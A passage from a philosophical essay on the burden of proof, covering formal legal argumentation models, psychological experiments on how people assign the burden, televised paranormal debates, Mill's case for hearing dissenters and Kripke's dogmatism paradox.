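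"Inertia" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because only the earlier evidence weighs against the passer-by. Aijaz and colleagues doubt that a very slight advantage shifts the burden, but they also suggest that the traveller should take whichever road clearly has more evidence for it, regardless of the total amount. If he has to choose now, a fairly small advantage seems enough.

The standard of proof determines how much easier it is to cast doubt on a claim than to outweigh the evidence for it. Suppose the altar has persuaded the councillors that a temple is four times as probable as no temple. If they only need to think a temple more likely than not, Colin needs evidence that is four times as likely if there was no temple as if there was one, which is almost exactly what the passer-by needs. If they want to be 75% sure before they put anything on the wall, he needs evidence only a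 little more than 1.3 times as likely.

### Asking the challenger to explain

In *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009), Rescorla agrees with foundationalists that a person who challenges an obvious claim, such as "I have a physical body", takes on an obligation. But in a passage that Aijaz and colleagues quote, he calls it a burden of explanation rather than a burden of proof. The challenger must make clear which premises he might accept, so that the speaker can look for common ground. The speaker keeps her own burden, so the obligation "expands to encompass both speaker and challenger".

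Explaining a doubt can save a lot of time. When Colin asked how Ruth knew that the altar was Roman, he might have thought that the inscription was a Victorian forgery. If so, reading it aloud would have wasted her time, and she should instead have looked for someone who could date the carving.

If the challenger refuses to explain his doubt, Rescorla thinks the speaker still has to defend her claim. Aijaz and colleagues would let her wait until he explains, at least in ordinary conversation. This seems right for "I have a physical body", since she can hardly guess what would satisfy someone who doubts that. It is less convincing for the altar, because if Ruth has a museum's report in her bag, she may as well show it to the council without first asking Colin what his objection is.

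Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, argues that an explanation is a better response to some presumptions than to others. A cognitive presumption favours the claim most likely to be true. A practical presumption favours the claim that is safer to act on when people have to decide soon and can't be sure. On the standard view, anyone who rejects either kind of presumption takes on the burden of proof. Bodlović thinks this view hides a difference between arguing, which is giving reasons the other person accepts or probably will accept, and explaining, which is giving one's own reasons whether or not the other person would accept them.

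In Bodlović's example of a cognitive presumption, Diane says that the Earth is a globe and Steve says that it is a disc. She cannot use the familiar evidence, because he evidently rejects it, and she does not know what he would accept instead. He then says that the government fabricated the evidence. She is not persuaded, but she learns that he thinks governments fabricate evidence about the shape of the Earth. She can reply that the government may have invented the flat Earth theory to distract people from a controversial law. This gives Steve a reason, by his own standards, to doubt that the Earth is flat, though it does not show that the Earth is a globe.

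Bodlović concludes that immediately after rejecting a cognitive presumption, a person may either argue or explain. Steve still has the global burden, and he will eventually need an argument if he wants to win. He could also remove the presumption without proving his own view, by undermining the evidence for a globe until both shapes were equally plausible. Diane would then have to argue for hers.

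In the example of a practical presumption, Mark and Alice would like to go to a party, but they intensely dislike John, who is about as likely as not to be there. They have agreed to stay at home unless they can be sure he won't be there, and their train is about to leave. Mark says they should skip the party, and Alice says they should go. She might explain that she read in the tea leaves that John isn't coming. Mark doesn't believe in tea leaves, so he is as unsure as before, and they stay at home, as they would have if she had said nothing. She would have used the time better by phoning John. Bodlović therefore thinks the rules of discussion should strongly recommend an argument here, even if they permit an explanation.

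Bodlović also says that Mark hardly needs an explanation, because he already knows that evidence of John's presence would persuade Alice to stay at home. That assumes she still wants to avoid John. A minute earlier she agreed to stay at home if in doubt, but now she wants to go. She may have heard something about John's plans, or decided that she could bear one evening with him. If so, Mark would waste his time looking for evidence of where John is, and a five-word explanation from Alice would prevent this.

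The two cases seem to differ mostly because of the train. If the party were next month, Mark and Alice would have time to explore each other's reasons. If Diane and Steve were in a sinking boat and had to decide which way to row, his theory about the government would be as unhelpful as the tea leaves. Bodlović's advice is sensible for people in a hurry, but that can happen with either kind of presumption.

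The party example also shows that people deciding together what to do can have a default. Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, quote Walton: "There is no global burden of proof in a deliberation dialogue". This fits the fork in the road, where neither route is the default if the evidence runs out, but not Mark and Alice, who have already agreed what they will do if they remain unsure.

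### Following a murder trial

Courts have clearer rules about how the burden passes, and researchers in artificial intelligence and law have modeled them formally. Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* models the burden of production, the burden of persuasion and the tactical burden. On their account, only the tactical burden moves between the parties, and it falls on whichever party would probably lose on an issue if neither side added anything more. Some legal writers say that the burden of production also passes back and forth during a trial, but Prakken and Sartor argue that a party meets this burden once it has produced enough evidence to raise an issue, and the court need not consider it again.

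In their example of a murder trial, the prosecution must persuade the court that there was a killing and that it was intentional. If it produces good evidence of both, the accused will probably be convicted, so the tactical burden passes to the defence. The defence then calls a witness who says the victim threatened the accused with a knife. This is enough to raise the issue of self-defence, so the defence has met its burden of production. The prosecution must now persuade the court that the killing was not in self-defence, and the defence does not have to prove that it was. The prosecution now has the tactical burden too, because an acquittal is likely.

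The prosecution then calls a witness who says the accused had time to run away. If the court is likely to believe this, the tactical burden returns to the defence, which shows that the witness was a friend of the victim. That may be enough to restore a reasonable doubt about whether the accused acted in self-defence. If the trial ended there, the accused would go free, even though nobody had proved there was a knife.

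Prakken and Sartor represent this as a game in which one player argues for a claim and the opponent attacks that argument with counterarguments. The first player has to defeat each counterargument with a stronger argument, while the opponent needs only arguments as strong as the ones they attack. The first player wins when the opponent has no reply left on any line of attack. The opponent therefore has the advantage that Colin had at the council meeting, where he could win by leaving the matter in doubt.

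In a civil case, each party can have the harder task on a different issue. Suppose a plaintiff says that a woman accepted his offer of a contract, and she says that she was insane when she accepted it. He has to prove the offer and the acceptance, and she has to prove the insanity. If the evidence about her sanity is evenly balanced, he wins. In the original game, one player had the harder task throughout, so Prakken had to change it to let the players swap roles from one issue to another.

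She would have a much lighter task if she simply denied accepting the offer. If he produced two witnesses who said she had accepted it, she would probably lose unless she replied. But she would only have to make the court doubt them, not prove that they were lying, because he would still have to prove that she accepted.

A party can also lose a point by staying silent, before anyone has produced evidence. Prakken and Sartor report that in Dutch and Italian civil cases, a judge must accept a factual claim that the other party does not contest. If the parish council had followed this rule, Colin would have lost by saying nothing after Ruth first mentioned the temple.

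### How strong the next argument must be

A party with the tactical burden needs to know how strong an argument the court will require. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) uses a computer model called Carneades to define four standards of proof. An audience, such as a jury, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. An argument counts only if no exception applies to it and, for each premise, either the audience accepts it or it meets its own standard of proof. In the table, α, β and γ are thresholds that the rules of each discussion must set.

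| Standard | What a claim needs |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | at least one argument for it that counts |
| Preponderance of evidence | its strongest supporting argument outweighs the strongest argument against it |
| Clear and convincing evidence | as for preponderance, and its strongest supporting argument weighs more than α and leads by more than β |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | as for clear and convincing evidence, and the strongest argument against it weighs less than γ |

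Suppose that α is 0.6, β is 0.2 and γ is 0.1, and that Ruth's strongest argument weighs 0.8 and Colin's 0.3. She meets every standard except the last. A better argument for the temple would not help her meet that one, even if it weighed 1. She has to weaken Colin's argument until it weighs less than 0.1. This is a plausible account of reasonable doubt, since a prosecutor with excellent evidence should still lose if there is a good reason to think the accused was elsewhere.

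The model compares the strongest arguments instead of adding up the weights, because arguments often depend on one another. Two witnesses who agree are usually more convincing than one, but if they come from a group whose members are more likely to back each other up when they are lying, their agreement should make the audience more suspicious. The audience therefore has to treat the two statements as a single argument and decide how much it weighs. The paper rejects probabilities partly because people rarely have the statistics to calculate them, which is often true, but people have no statistics for the weights either.

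Carneades also includes a burden of claiming and a burden of questioning, which apply while the parties are settling what they disagree about. As in Prakken and Sartor's account, only the tactical burden passes back and forth. But in Carneades, a party that has met its burden of production can later fail to meet it if the opponent defeats that party's only argument. Prakken and Sartor would say that the party had already met that burden and now risked losing for a different reason.

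### Breaking a tie

*Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) shows what a burden does when two arguments attack each other and neither is stronger. Suppose argument A concludes that there was a temple and argument B concludes that there was not.

The model first labels the arguments without considering the burden. An argument is accepted if every argument attacking it is rejected, rejected if any argument attacking it is accepted, and undecided otherwise. Because A and B attack each other, these rules allow either one to be accepted and the other rejected, or both to be undecided. Calegari and Sartor choose the labelling with the fewest accepted arguments, so A and B are both undecided.

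In the second stage, the model rejects an undecided argument for a claim that carries the burden of persuasion if the argument fails to beat an opposing argument that the model has not rejected. If the burden is on the claim that there was a temple, the model rejects A, because A is no stronger than B and the model has not rejected B. It then accepts B, because the burden is on the opposite claim and nothing stronger defeats B. If the burden were on the claim that there was no temple, the model would accept A and reject B. Arguments that the model accepted or rejected in the first stage keep their labels, so the burden affects only the arguments left undecided.

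Calegari and Sartor model a case in which a patient who has suffered harm sues a doctor. Under the Italian rule they use, the doctor has to prove that she was not negligent. She was not negligent if she followed the medical guidelines, but the evidence on whether she did is evenly balanced. If there were no burden of proof, the model would leave her negligence and liability undecided. Because she has the burden, it rejects her argument that she was careful, accepts that she was negligent, and holds her liable. The result is the same even if the patient has the burden of proving liability, because the model settles the earlier steps of an argument first, so the patient can rely on the doctor's negligence once the doctor has failed to disprove it.

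The model can then either leave it undecided whether the doctor followed the guidelines, or go back and label the claim that she did not as "accepted". Leaving it undecided is better. A court has to act as if she was negligent, but her failure to prove that she followed the guidelines is not evidence that she broke them. For the same reason, if Ruth fails to persuade the council, it is misleading to label the claim that there was no temple as "accepted", because the council has accepted only that it should not put up the plaque.

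### Answering incompatible objections

A person who must reply next may face several objections that could not all be true. Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026), in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, ask whether she needs one consistent story that answers all of them. In their example, Miss Scarlett says she was not at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard says he saw her leave the library by the west exit at the time, and Mr Green says he saw her leave by the east exit. Mrs White can testify that Mustard was in the lounge with her and Professor Plum, and Plum can testify that Green was in the study with him and Mrs White. These two replies contradict each other, so Miss Scarlett cannot use both.

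Under most earlier models, she would have no adequate defence. Andrews and colleagues think this is unfair, because her accusers can switch between incompatible stories while she has to stick to one. They consider her position tenable if she has a consistent reply to every consistent line of attack. She can answer Mustard with Mrs White's testimony, or Green with Plum's, and nobody can consistently press both accusations.

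They set a harder test for longer disputes, in which players must stand by everything they have already said. A defender who can answer every opening objection may still lose, because an early reply can rule out one she needs later. They also think it likely that a reasonable defender will ignore an objection that her opponent never defends. A challenger who offers a reason would then have a local burden of proof, even if he has nothing to prove overall.

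This is a good account of what a defendant has to do, since she needs only to show that nobody has made a case against her. It works less well for people with a global burden. At most one of Miss Scarlett's two replies can be true, so having both does little to show where she was. If Ruth told one councillor that the altar was local stone, and another that the Romans had brought it from the town for their temple, the council would be right to ask which she believed.

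### What someone has to decide beforehand

Users of these models have to specify who bears the burden, how strong each argument is, and what standard it must meet before the models can determine who wins. Prakken and Sartor note that courts have some freedom to depart from the usual allocation, for example out of fairness, and that the parties can argue about the allocation itself. They have modelled such arguments elsewhere, but someone has to bear the burden in those arguments too. In court, a judge can end this regress.

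If Sinnott-Armstrong is right that the usual rules for assigning the burden all fail in philosophy, philosophers would have no agreed way to start using Calegari and Sartor's model. Whoever assigns the burden also decides which side wins when the two arguments are evenly matched.

People can still use the models to check whether they need to argue about the burden. Ruth and Colin could work out who would win if she had the burden and who would win if he had it. If the same person wins both times, the evidence has settled the matter and they can stop arguing about the burden. Otherwise, the evidence will not settle the matter unless they find more of it.

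### When both parties fail

In their original argument, Ruth said that there was a temple and Colin said that there was not. If everyone who asserts something must defend it, both had a burden, and both failed to meet it because neither had any evidence. It is hard to say what should happen next, because treating unproven claims as false would make both claims false, which is a contradiction. If failing to meet a burden instead means that the other side wins, then both Ruth and Colin have won.

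In the legal proceedings that Cargile describes, a judge could prevent this by assigning the burden to one party or the other. Calegari and Sartor avoid the problem similarly by requiring the burdened claims to be consistent with one another, so nobody can put a burden on both "there was a temple" and "there was no temple". Without that requirement, their rules would both accept and reject the same argument.

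Dare and Kingsbury may still be right that both sides usually need equally good evidence. Two people can each need evidence for what they believe without either winning just because the other has none. The contradiction comes from treating a failure to prove a claim as proof that it is false. If Ruth and Colin only have to withdraw what they cannot support, they can both do so and withhold judgement about the temple, which is probably what they should have done in the first place.

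Withdrawing is harder when somebody has to act. Suppose Ruth and Colin each claim a gold ring that the gravedigger found, and neither can prove it is theirs. The vicar can keep it in the safe until someone produces better evidence. A traveller who is running late and has no evidence for either road can't wait like this. He has to go left or right, so he might as well toss a coin.

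## How people assign the burden in everyday arguments

In *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof*, the psychologists Jeremy Bailenson and Lance Rips (1996) asked people to read disputes between two speakers and choose the one with the greater burden of proof. Readers put more of the burden on whoever made the first claim. They sometimes put less of it on a speaker who ended the dispute with a challenge such as "What's your evidence?"

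To check whether first speakers had simply made worse arguments, Bailenson and Rips (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof*, tested whether the effect remained when both sides were equally convincing. They wrote nine disputes of six statements each, mostly about entertainment, politics or college life. In one, described in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof in Interactive Arguments* (Bailenson, 1997), Pat says baseball has more breaks in the action than other sports, and Jim says it has fewer. Pat complains about sitting through the side changes, Jim answers that the only long break comes after the seventh inning, and each then makes one more point. Half the readers saw Pat begin and half saw Jim begin, with the same claims on each side.

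The 48 readers, all psychology students, named the speaker who had "got more to do" to prove that he or she was correct, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. In a separate booklet, they rated the strength of every claim. They chose the first speaker in 58% of the disputes, which would rarely happen by chance (t(47) = 3.28, p < .01). Yet they rated a claim as equally strong whichever speaker made it. Bailenson had also pretested the claims and replaced some in six of the nine disputes so that neither side had a much better case.

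The two 1997 papers almost certainly describe the same experiment, because they have the same number of readers and the same test statistic. According to Dare and Kingsbury, Bailenson reported in *Contrast Ratio* (2001) that people tend to think the person who starts an argument has the burden of proof.

Each side went first half the time, so the first speaker's greater burden cannot come from one side's claims being less probable, less widely accepted or more dangerous to get wrong. Both speakers asserted something, so the rule that whoever asserts a claim must defend it would give both a burden. In the baseball dispute the second speaker always had the last word, which could have been the real advantage, but Bailenson says that in the 1996 experiments the first speaker had the greater burden regardless of who spoke last.

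The effect is small, though. Students chose the first speaker in about 5.2 of the nine disputes on average, compared with 4.5 expected by chance. The average would have been about the same if one student in six had followed a strict rule that the first speaker bears the burden and the rest had chosen at random. But the standard deviation of the students' totals would then have been about 2.2 disputes, whereas the test statistic implies about 1.5. A figure of 1.5 is roughly what one would expect if all the students leaned slightly towards the first speaker and none followed a rule.

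The question the students answered was also rather vague. Someone can have "more to do" because her evidence is weaker, because it is her turn to reply, or because she will lose if nobody says anything more. Students who thought Pat and Jim had equally much to do still had to circle one name, and could signal this only by reporting low confidence.

Bailenson and Rips suggest that the effect comes from the speakers' roles. The first speaker sets the terms of the argument, while the second mostly responds, asks for clarification and points out mistakes. Alternatively, the same sentence may sound more like a denial when it comes second. If Jim opens by saying that baseball has fewer breaks than other sports, he seems to be proposing a theory about baseball, but if Pat has just said the opposite, he seems only to be disagreeing with her. Readers who think that deniers have less to prove would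 then expect less proof from whoever spoke second.

### What happens to the opening claim

Bailenson and Rips also found that people thought less of an opening claim when they read it as part of an argument. A group of 23 people rated all the claims in a shuffled list, without knowing which argument they came from, and gave the opening claims an average of 3.09 out of 7. The same claims averaged 2.67 in the two-sided disputes. A third group of 48 read only one speaker's three statements and gave the opening claims an average of 2.50.

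The last figure is surprising because nobody was disagreeing with the speaker, and the other two statements supported the opening claim. Perhaps a bare claim such as "baseball has more breaks" seems weak next to the reasons for it, and stronger in a list of unrelated remarks. Or perhaps giving reasons for a claim suggests that it needs them, which was roughly Whately's worry about the man who answers an accusation by collecting proofs of his innocence. Whatever the cause, this effect cannot explain why the first speaker had the greater burden, since the second speaker's opening claim did just as badly.

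How convincing people found the claims predicted where they placed the burden less well than one might expect. Bailenson reports that students who thought a side's middle and final claims were stronger gave that side less of the burden, with correlations of −0.32 and −0.39. Bailenson and Rips calculated the correlations differently and found none that was statistically significant in the two-sided disputes. Relying on either result would be unwise.

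### Refusing to give reasons

People are much less divided about speakers who refuse to defend what they have said. *The Opening Stage* describes several experiments in which van Eemeren and his colleagues asked Dutch students and school pupils to rate replies from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one dialogue, somebody calls a friend's friend a little bit sneaky. When the other person asks why, the first speaker says, "Explain to me why he isn't then." The table compares several such replies with sound ones from the same experiments.

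| How the speaker avoids giving a reason | Mean rating | Sound replies |
|---|---|---|
| telling the other person to prove the opposite | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| calling the claim self-evident | 3.04 | 4.68 |
| "I guarantee you that..." | 3.29 | 5.18 |
| "Trust me" | 2.77 | 5.14 |
| rewording the claim so that nothing counts against it | 2.93 | 4.76 |

The first two experiments had only 39 and 32 participants, but 154 people rated the guarantees and appeals to trust, and another 83 gave very similar ratings when that experiment was repeated. The researchers distrust the last row because too many of the dialogues were about national stereotypes and the pupils worked out what the study was for. Two pupils crossed out "The French are hedonists" and wrote that the Dutch are stingy.

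To check whether people dislike these replies only because ignoring a question is rude, the researchers asked some participants to explain their ratings. Of 301 explanations for the replies that called a claim self-evident, about 52% concerned the lack of supporting reasons and only about 5% concerned manners. Most of the rest were impossible to interpret. When a speaker told the other person to prove the opposite, about three quarters of those asked could say what was wrong, often with a maxim like "Whoever alleges, has to prove". But barely a third could state the rule when a speaker called the claim self-evident, and nobody could when the speaker gave a personal guarantee. Most could still see the fault in the particular case, such as that a manager cannot promise the economy will recover. So people may object to evasion without having a general rule about assertion in mind.

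These ratings do not settle the dispute between egalitarians and foundationalists, because they are averaged over both obvious and controversial claims. A foundationalist would let a speaker refuse to defend an obvious claim but not a controversial one, and the average cannot show whether people make that distinction. In the self-evidence dialogues, for example, one speaker says that smoking is bad for one's health, while another says that the Dutch government should have done everything possible to save the aircraft maker Fokker.

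### When both sides have a view

In nearly all of those dialogues, only one person had made a claim. In *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here*, Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2002) tested disputes in which both sides had taken a position and one refused to defend it. Their participants were 70 Dutch school pupils aged 17 and 18. Each dialogue began with a short description of the disagreement. Where possible, the description concealed who had spoken first, in case the pupils thought that this person should start, which was a sensible precaution given what Bailenson and Rips had found.

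Sixteen of the 32 dialogues contained a refusal, four of each kind:

- Anita accuses Robert of cheating on her and tells him to prove that he didn't. He says that she should prove that he did.
- Eric wants to raise the speed limit from 120 to 150 kilometres an hour. When he asks Peter why it should stay at 120, Peter tells him to explain why it should be 150.
- John thinks that Dutch pupils learn French more easily than English, and Ellen holds the usual opposite view. When he asks for her reasons, she tells him to give his.
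- Two members of a political party disagree about whether a man called Adams is suitable for parliament, and the one who thinks he is unsuitable refuses to say why.

The pupils thought people in Robert's position were as reasonable as speakers who had done nothing wrong, whose replies averaged almost 5.7. They judged the other three kinds of refusal unreasonable, but were more lenient towards Peter and Ellen, who were defending the existing limit and the accepted opinion, than towards the party member, who had no such advantage.

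This puts the pupils somewhere between Whately and the pragma-dialecticians. Whately would let Peter wait for an argument for the higher limit, while van Eemeren and his colleagues say that Peter and Eric must each defend a position and that only the order in which they do so is open. The pupils thought the presumption partly excused Peter's refusal. They may also have noticed that Eric, like John, demanded reasons without having given any.

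Unlike the others, Robert is denying something, may have no way to prove his innocence, and could be badly hurt by a false accusation. The researchers emphasise the second difference, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from those of the other two. A useful comparison would be an accused man who could easily clear himself, say by showing a train ticket.

Some people are also better than others at telling a proper answer from an evasion. Ricco (2011), in *Individual differences in distinguishing licit from illicit ways of discharging the burden*, gave college students arguments containing four types of response to a challenge. The first of two studies established which types the students accepted as legitimate defences, and found that they distinguished between two ways of using a challenge as a defence. Distinctions of this kind are reasonable, because asking Colin why he doubts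 that the altar is Roman could help Ruth answer him, while telling him to prove that it isn't would only avoid answering.

In the second study, Ricco found that students were better at recognising legitimate answers if they knew more about the norms of good discussion, were more inclined to argue, or thought well of arguing. Students who tended to stand back and criticise a view were also better at it, as were those who tended to try to understand a view from the inside. These correlations do not show that teaching people the norms would improve their judgement, though it seems worth trying.

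### Television debates about the paranormal

People have more reason to evade the burden of proof when they take part in an argument than when they read about one. Doury studied French television debates, most of them from 1989 onwards, between supporters and opponents of astrology, parapsychology and the study of UFOs. Neither side wanted to have to prove anything.

Supporters often talked as if they had already proved their case. They said earlier researchers had "established" telepathy, or that American laboratories had tested a treatment that the French were too narrow-minded to accept. The parapsychologist Yves Lignon said hundreds of thousands of experiments around the world had succeeded. In one debate, he said he had published his experiments in scientific papers and asked his opponent where, how and why they were wrong.

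Doury says this shifts the burden and may beg the question, because it assumes what the other side disputes. That seems right about the vague references to American laboratories. But Lignon's question would have been fair if he had presented a particular experiment, just as it was fair for Ruth to expect a reply once she had produced the altar. Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of experiments in a television studio, so his opponent could reasonably have asked him to pick the best one.

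Other supporters made their claims more believable by claiming less. The biologist Rémy Chauvin said he had met only three mediums in forty-two years, which makes him sound careful and reduces the number of cases he might have to defend.

The opponents usually appealed to the old maxim that the burden of proof falls on the one who makes the claim. When asked for his position on clairvoyance, the rationalist professor Yves Galifret cited this rule and said that he had nothing to prove. He then compared himself to someone who says that the king is naked and expects others to show that the king is clothed. The comparison does not help his case, because "the king is naked" is also a claim, and the speaker could support it by pointing.

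Galifret's opponent, a medium called Magus Dessuart, replied that the burden of proof should fall on the scientists, because mediums have no technical training and cannot explain how clairvoyance works. This is a version of the argument that the burden should fall on whoever has better access to the evidence. But Galifret was asking whether clairvoyance happens, not how it works, and a medium can make predictions for other people to check without technical training. Galifret made much the same point by quoting the French writer Fontenelle's advice to make sure of a fact before looking for its cause.

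In another programme, two UFO hunters examined a round mark on a mountainside. They rejected mushrooms as the cause because mushrooms would not grow so regularly, and a party because there were no cans or cigarette ends. They then took the lack of these explanations as evidence that a UFO had landed. Ruling out alternatives can be good evidence for the remaining explanation, but only if that explanation was fairly probable to begin with and the list of alternatives was nearly complete, and neither condition was met here.

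Doury concludes that speakers negotiate the burden as they argue rather than simply inheriting it from a rule. This is a convincing description of these programmes, but Doury chose very hostile debates and expects people in friendlier ones to accept the burden less reluctantly. Negotiating the burden also doesn't make every outcome equally good. If Lignon had talked his opponent into accepting it, telepathy would have been no better supported than before.

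### From practice to norms

Dare and Kingsbury similarly reply that people often allocate burdens mistakenly, so the experiments cannot show that an allocation is legitimate. They are clearly right about the first-speaker effect, because the evidence about the site would have been the same if Colin had opened the conversation by saying that there was never a temple.

The habit might still be a useful shortcut. People who start arguments are often accusing someone or proposing a change, and in those cases there are good reasons to ask them to begin. Bailenson and Rips removed this connection by letting each side start equally often, and the students may have kept using a habit that usually serves them well. But people don't need the shortcut when they can see what each speaker is proposing.

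The ratings of evasion matter more to van Eemeren and his colleagues because they think a good rule of discussion must help people resolve disagreements and be acceptable to the people who use it. Experiments can test acceptability directly, and the rule that people must defend their standpoints does quite well. The experiments provide no evidence about whether the rule helps resolve disagreements, since nobody checked whether the speakers would have resolved theirs.

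These findings also bear on Rhode's advice to philosophers who want to persuade. Onlookers evidently think worse of a speaker's reply when she refuses to give reasons, even if she has a presumption on her side. She therefore has some reason to answer a question that her audience might take seriously. But the participants rated how reasonable the replies were, not whether they believed the claims. Someone could think that Peter was rude to Eric and still want to keep the speed limit at 120.

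### Judging a debate

Suppose two debaters are equally good and a judge gives the win to whichever seems to have less left to prove. If the judge leans as the students did, the first speaker will lose 58% of the time, so speaking second instead of first raises a debater's chance of winning from 42% to 58%. The order probably matters less when one debater is much better.

This figure may not hold in a trial or a long debate, because the students read only six sentences and Bailenson and Rips mention other research in which order worked differently. In one study, the earliest evidence shaped how mock jurors understood everything that followed, while in another mock trial the latest evidence had the most influence. Doury adds that speakers sometimes accept the burden willingly because it lets them go first and frame the discussion. A first speaker might therefore influence what people talk about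 and still seem to have more to prove.

The organisers of a written debate can give half the judges the arguments in one order and the other half the reverse. A single judge can at least ask whether she would have reached the same verdict if the second speaker had opened. If one side deserves a heavier burden, for example because it wants to change a law, she should decide that before the debate starts and apply it whoever speaks first. Otherwise she may add to a speaker's burden twice, once for proposing a change and again for opening the debate.

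A judge should be careful with a question asked in the last few seconds of a debate. "What's your evidence?" is a fair question, and a debater who doesn't answer it despite having time deserves to lose some credit. But if the debate ended before he could reply, the judge can't infer from his silence whether he had an answer.

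## Whether a person must listen to dissenters

A dissenter, someone who rejects or questions a view that the relevant community accepts, may not get a hearing. Suppose nearly everyone in the village believes in the temple, and Colin, who dissents, therefore bears the burden of proof. That burden alone does not justify Ruth in ignoring him until he has proved his case, because he can't prove it to anyone unless somebody listens.

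What people owe a dissenter depends on whether he is asking them to let him speak, listen to him, reply or change their minds.

If the dissenter bears the burden of proof, he must be allowed to speak. A parish council that told him to prove there was no temple, but forbade him to mention the subject, would be like a court that ordered a prosecutor to prove her case and then locked her out. Letting him speak inconveniences the villagers very little, because they don't have to stay and listen.

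The villagers can hold Colin's failure to prove his case against him only if somebody has read his letters. Reading them takes time, but Ruth doesn't have to do it herself. If three councillors say they have read his evidence and found it weak, she can reasonably rely on them, unless each of them left the reading to the other two.

Foundationalists think nobody owes Colin a reply if he challenges the claim without giving a reason. If he does give one, such as that medieval builders brought the altar from elsewhere, the people arguing with him should answer it or admit that they can't. Dare and Kingsbury want reasons from both sides, so they would expect more of the villagers. But one good reply can serve for everyone who raises the same point, so Ruth might only have to give Colin a leaflet containing it.

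Ruth should change her mind if Colin's evidence is good enough, even if he was rude and she only overheard him. If it isn't, she can listen to him at length and still believe in the temple, because nobody owes him a change of mind as a courtesy.

A commenter in the online discussion *How to respond to a series of defiantly persistent evidence* suggests that "the burden of proof is on the person who wants to change minds", while anyone who wants to find the truth has a burden of curiosity. On this view, Colin has to prove his case if he wants to convert Ruth, but if Ruth wants to know what stood under the church, she has her own reason to listen, whoever bears the burden of proof.

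### Mill's arguments

The best-known case for letting dissenters speak is in chapter 2 of *On Liberty*, which John Stuart Mill published in 1859. Mill argues that an opinion people want to silence may be true, and that people who silence it because they are sure it is false assume they are infallible. It may also be only partly true. Accepted opinions are rarely the whole truth, so people need dissenting ones to supply what is missing. Even if the accepted opinion is completely true, people who never hear it contested will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They will not know the grounds for it, and in time they may repeat the words with little idea of what they mean.

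For Mill, a person assumes infallibility when he decides a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not when he merely feels sure. Ruth would be doing this if she persuaded the vicar to keep Colin's article out of the parish magazine, but not if she walked away from him at a party. The possibility that a dissenter is right is therefore a reason not to silence him, and a reason for someone who could tell whether he is right to listen. If Colin thinks the church tower is about to fall, a surveyor should hear him, but the whole village need not.

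The argument about partial truth also requires only that some people listen. Mill admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, and thought it mostly benefits calmer bystanders. Ruth and Colin may never learn anything from each other, but a neighbour who listens to both might conclude that the Romans built something under the church, but not a temple.

The argument about dead dogma is different, because it concerns what each believer understands. Mill wrote that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that". He thought people should hear objections from someone who believes them, because a teacher who is about to refute an objection seldom does it justice. He also considered the view that ordinary people can leave objections to experts, as long as somebody can always answer them. He replied that even then somebody must be free to state the objections,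 since otherwise nobody could know that they had been answered. This is a good reply, but it supports letting dissenters speak and having experts hear them, and doesn't show that everyone must listen.

Mill was thinking mainly of morals, religion and politics, where his argument works best. A person who has never heard a good case against her politics probably understands them less well. It is much less clear that she needs to hear from people who think the Earth is flat. Even when she needs to hear objections, she could get them from one good book by an opponent. Mill said that if an important truth has no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments they can. So Ruth may owe it to herself to learn the case against the temple, but this does not give Colin in particular a claim on her time.

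Mill also wrote that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". This safeguard offers little protection unless someone considers the objections.

### Kripke's paradox

Mill thought that people could learn from objections to what they believe. The American philosopher Saul Kripke found an argument that people should resolve to ignore all evidence against anything they *know*. He presented it in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out his steps, which go roughly as follows for a driver who knows that her car is in the car park:

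1. She knows that her car is in the car park.
2. She also knows that if it is there, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading, because it supports a false conclusion.
3. So she knows that any evidence that her car isn't there is misleading.
4. If she let such evidence influence her, she would lose a true belief or gain a false one, which is what she most wants to avoid.
5. So she should resolve now not to let any such evidence influence her.

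Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example of a woman whose reliable colleague, Doug, reports that he saw someone tow away a car just like hers. She would be foolish to dismiss his report on the grounds that she knows where her car is.

Gilbert Harman, who published a version of the paradox in 1973, answered that new evidence can change what a person knows. Suppose the driver was 99% sure that her car was in the car park, and that Doug is 99 times more likely to make his report if someone has towed it than if nobody has. His report should lower her confidence to 50%. She then no longer knows that her car is there, so she no longer knows that his report is misleading. The report is still misleading *if* the car is there, but that doesn't help her, because she doesn't know whether it is.

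Kripke replied that he was talking about a resolution made in advance. Before Doug rings, the driver still knows where her car is, and if she switches off her phone she will never hear the evidence that would destroy her knowledge. The Encyclopedia describes Bob Beddor's answer, which draws on a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good. Good showed that people can expect to do best by gathering evidence when they give up almost nothing to get it. If the driver takes the call, she can still walk to the car park if that seems best, or save herself the walk if it doesn't. Beddor adds that it is irrational to intend to do something one can foresee will be irrational, so she should not plan to avoid the call.

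This seems right about the phone call, but Good's result depends on two assumptions that often fail with dissenters. It assumes that getting the evidence takes almost no time, and listening to a dissenter can take a whole afternoon. It also assumes that the listener will give the evidence the weight it deserves, but a clever speaker may talk her into something false. Neither problem gives Ruth a reason to refuse if Colin only wants her to look at a photograph.

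Harman's answer also leaves out evidence that is too weak to destroy knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a run of heads from a coin that somebody knows to be fair. Suppose she is 99.9% sure it is fair, and the only other possibility is that it has two heads. Five heads in a row are 32 times likelier with a two-headed coin, so her confidence should fall to about 97%. She may still know that the coin is fair, and therefore that the five heads are misleading. But if she ignores them for that reason, and then ignores the next five too, she will still be 99.9% sure the coin is fair after ten heads. By then she should think it slightly more likely than not that the coin has two heads. People can make the same mistake by dismissing dissenters one at a time when each has a small piece of independent evidence.

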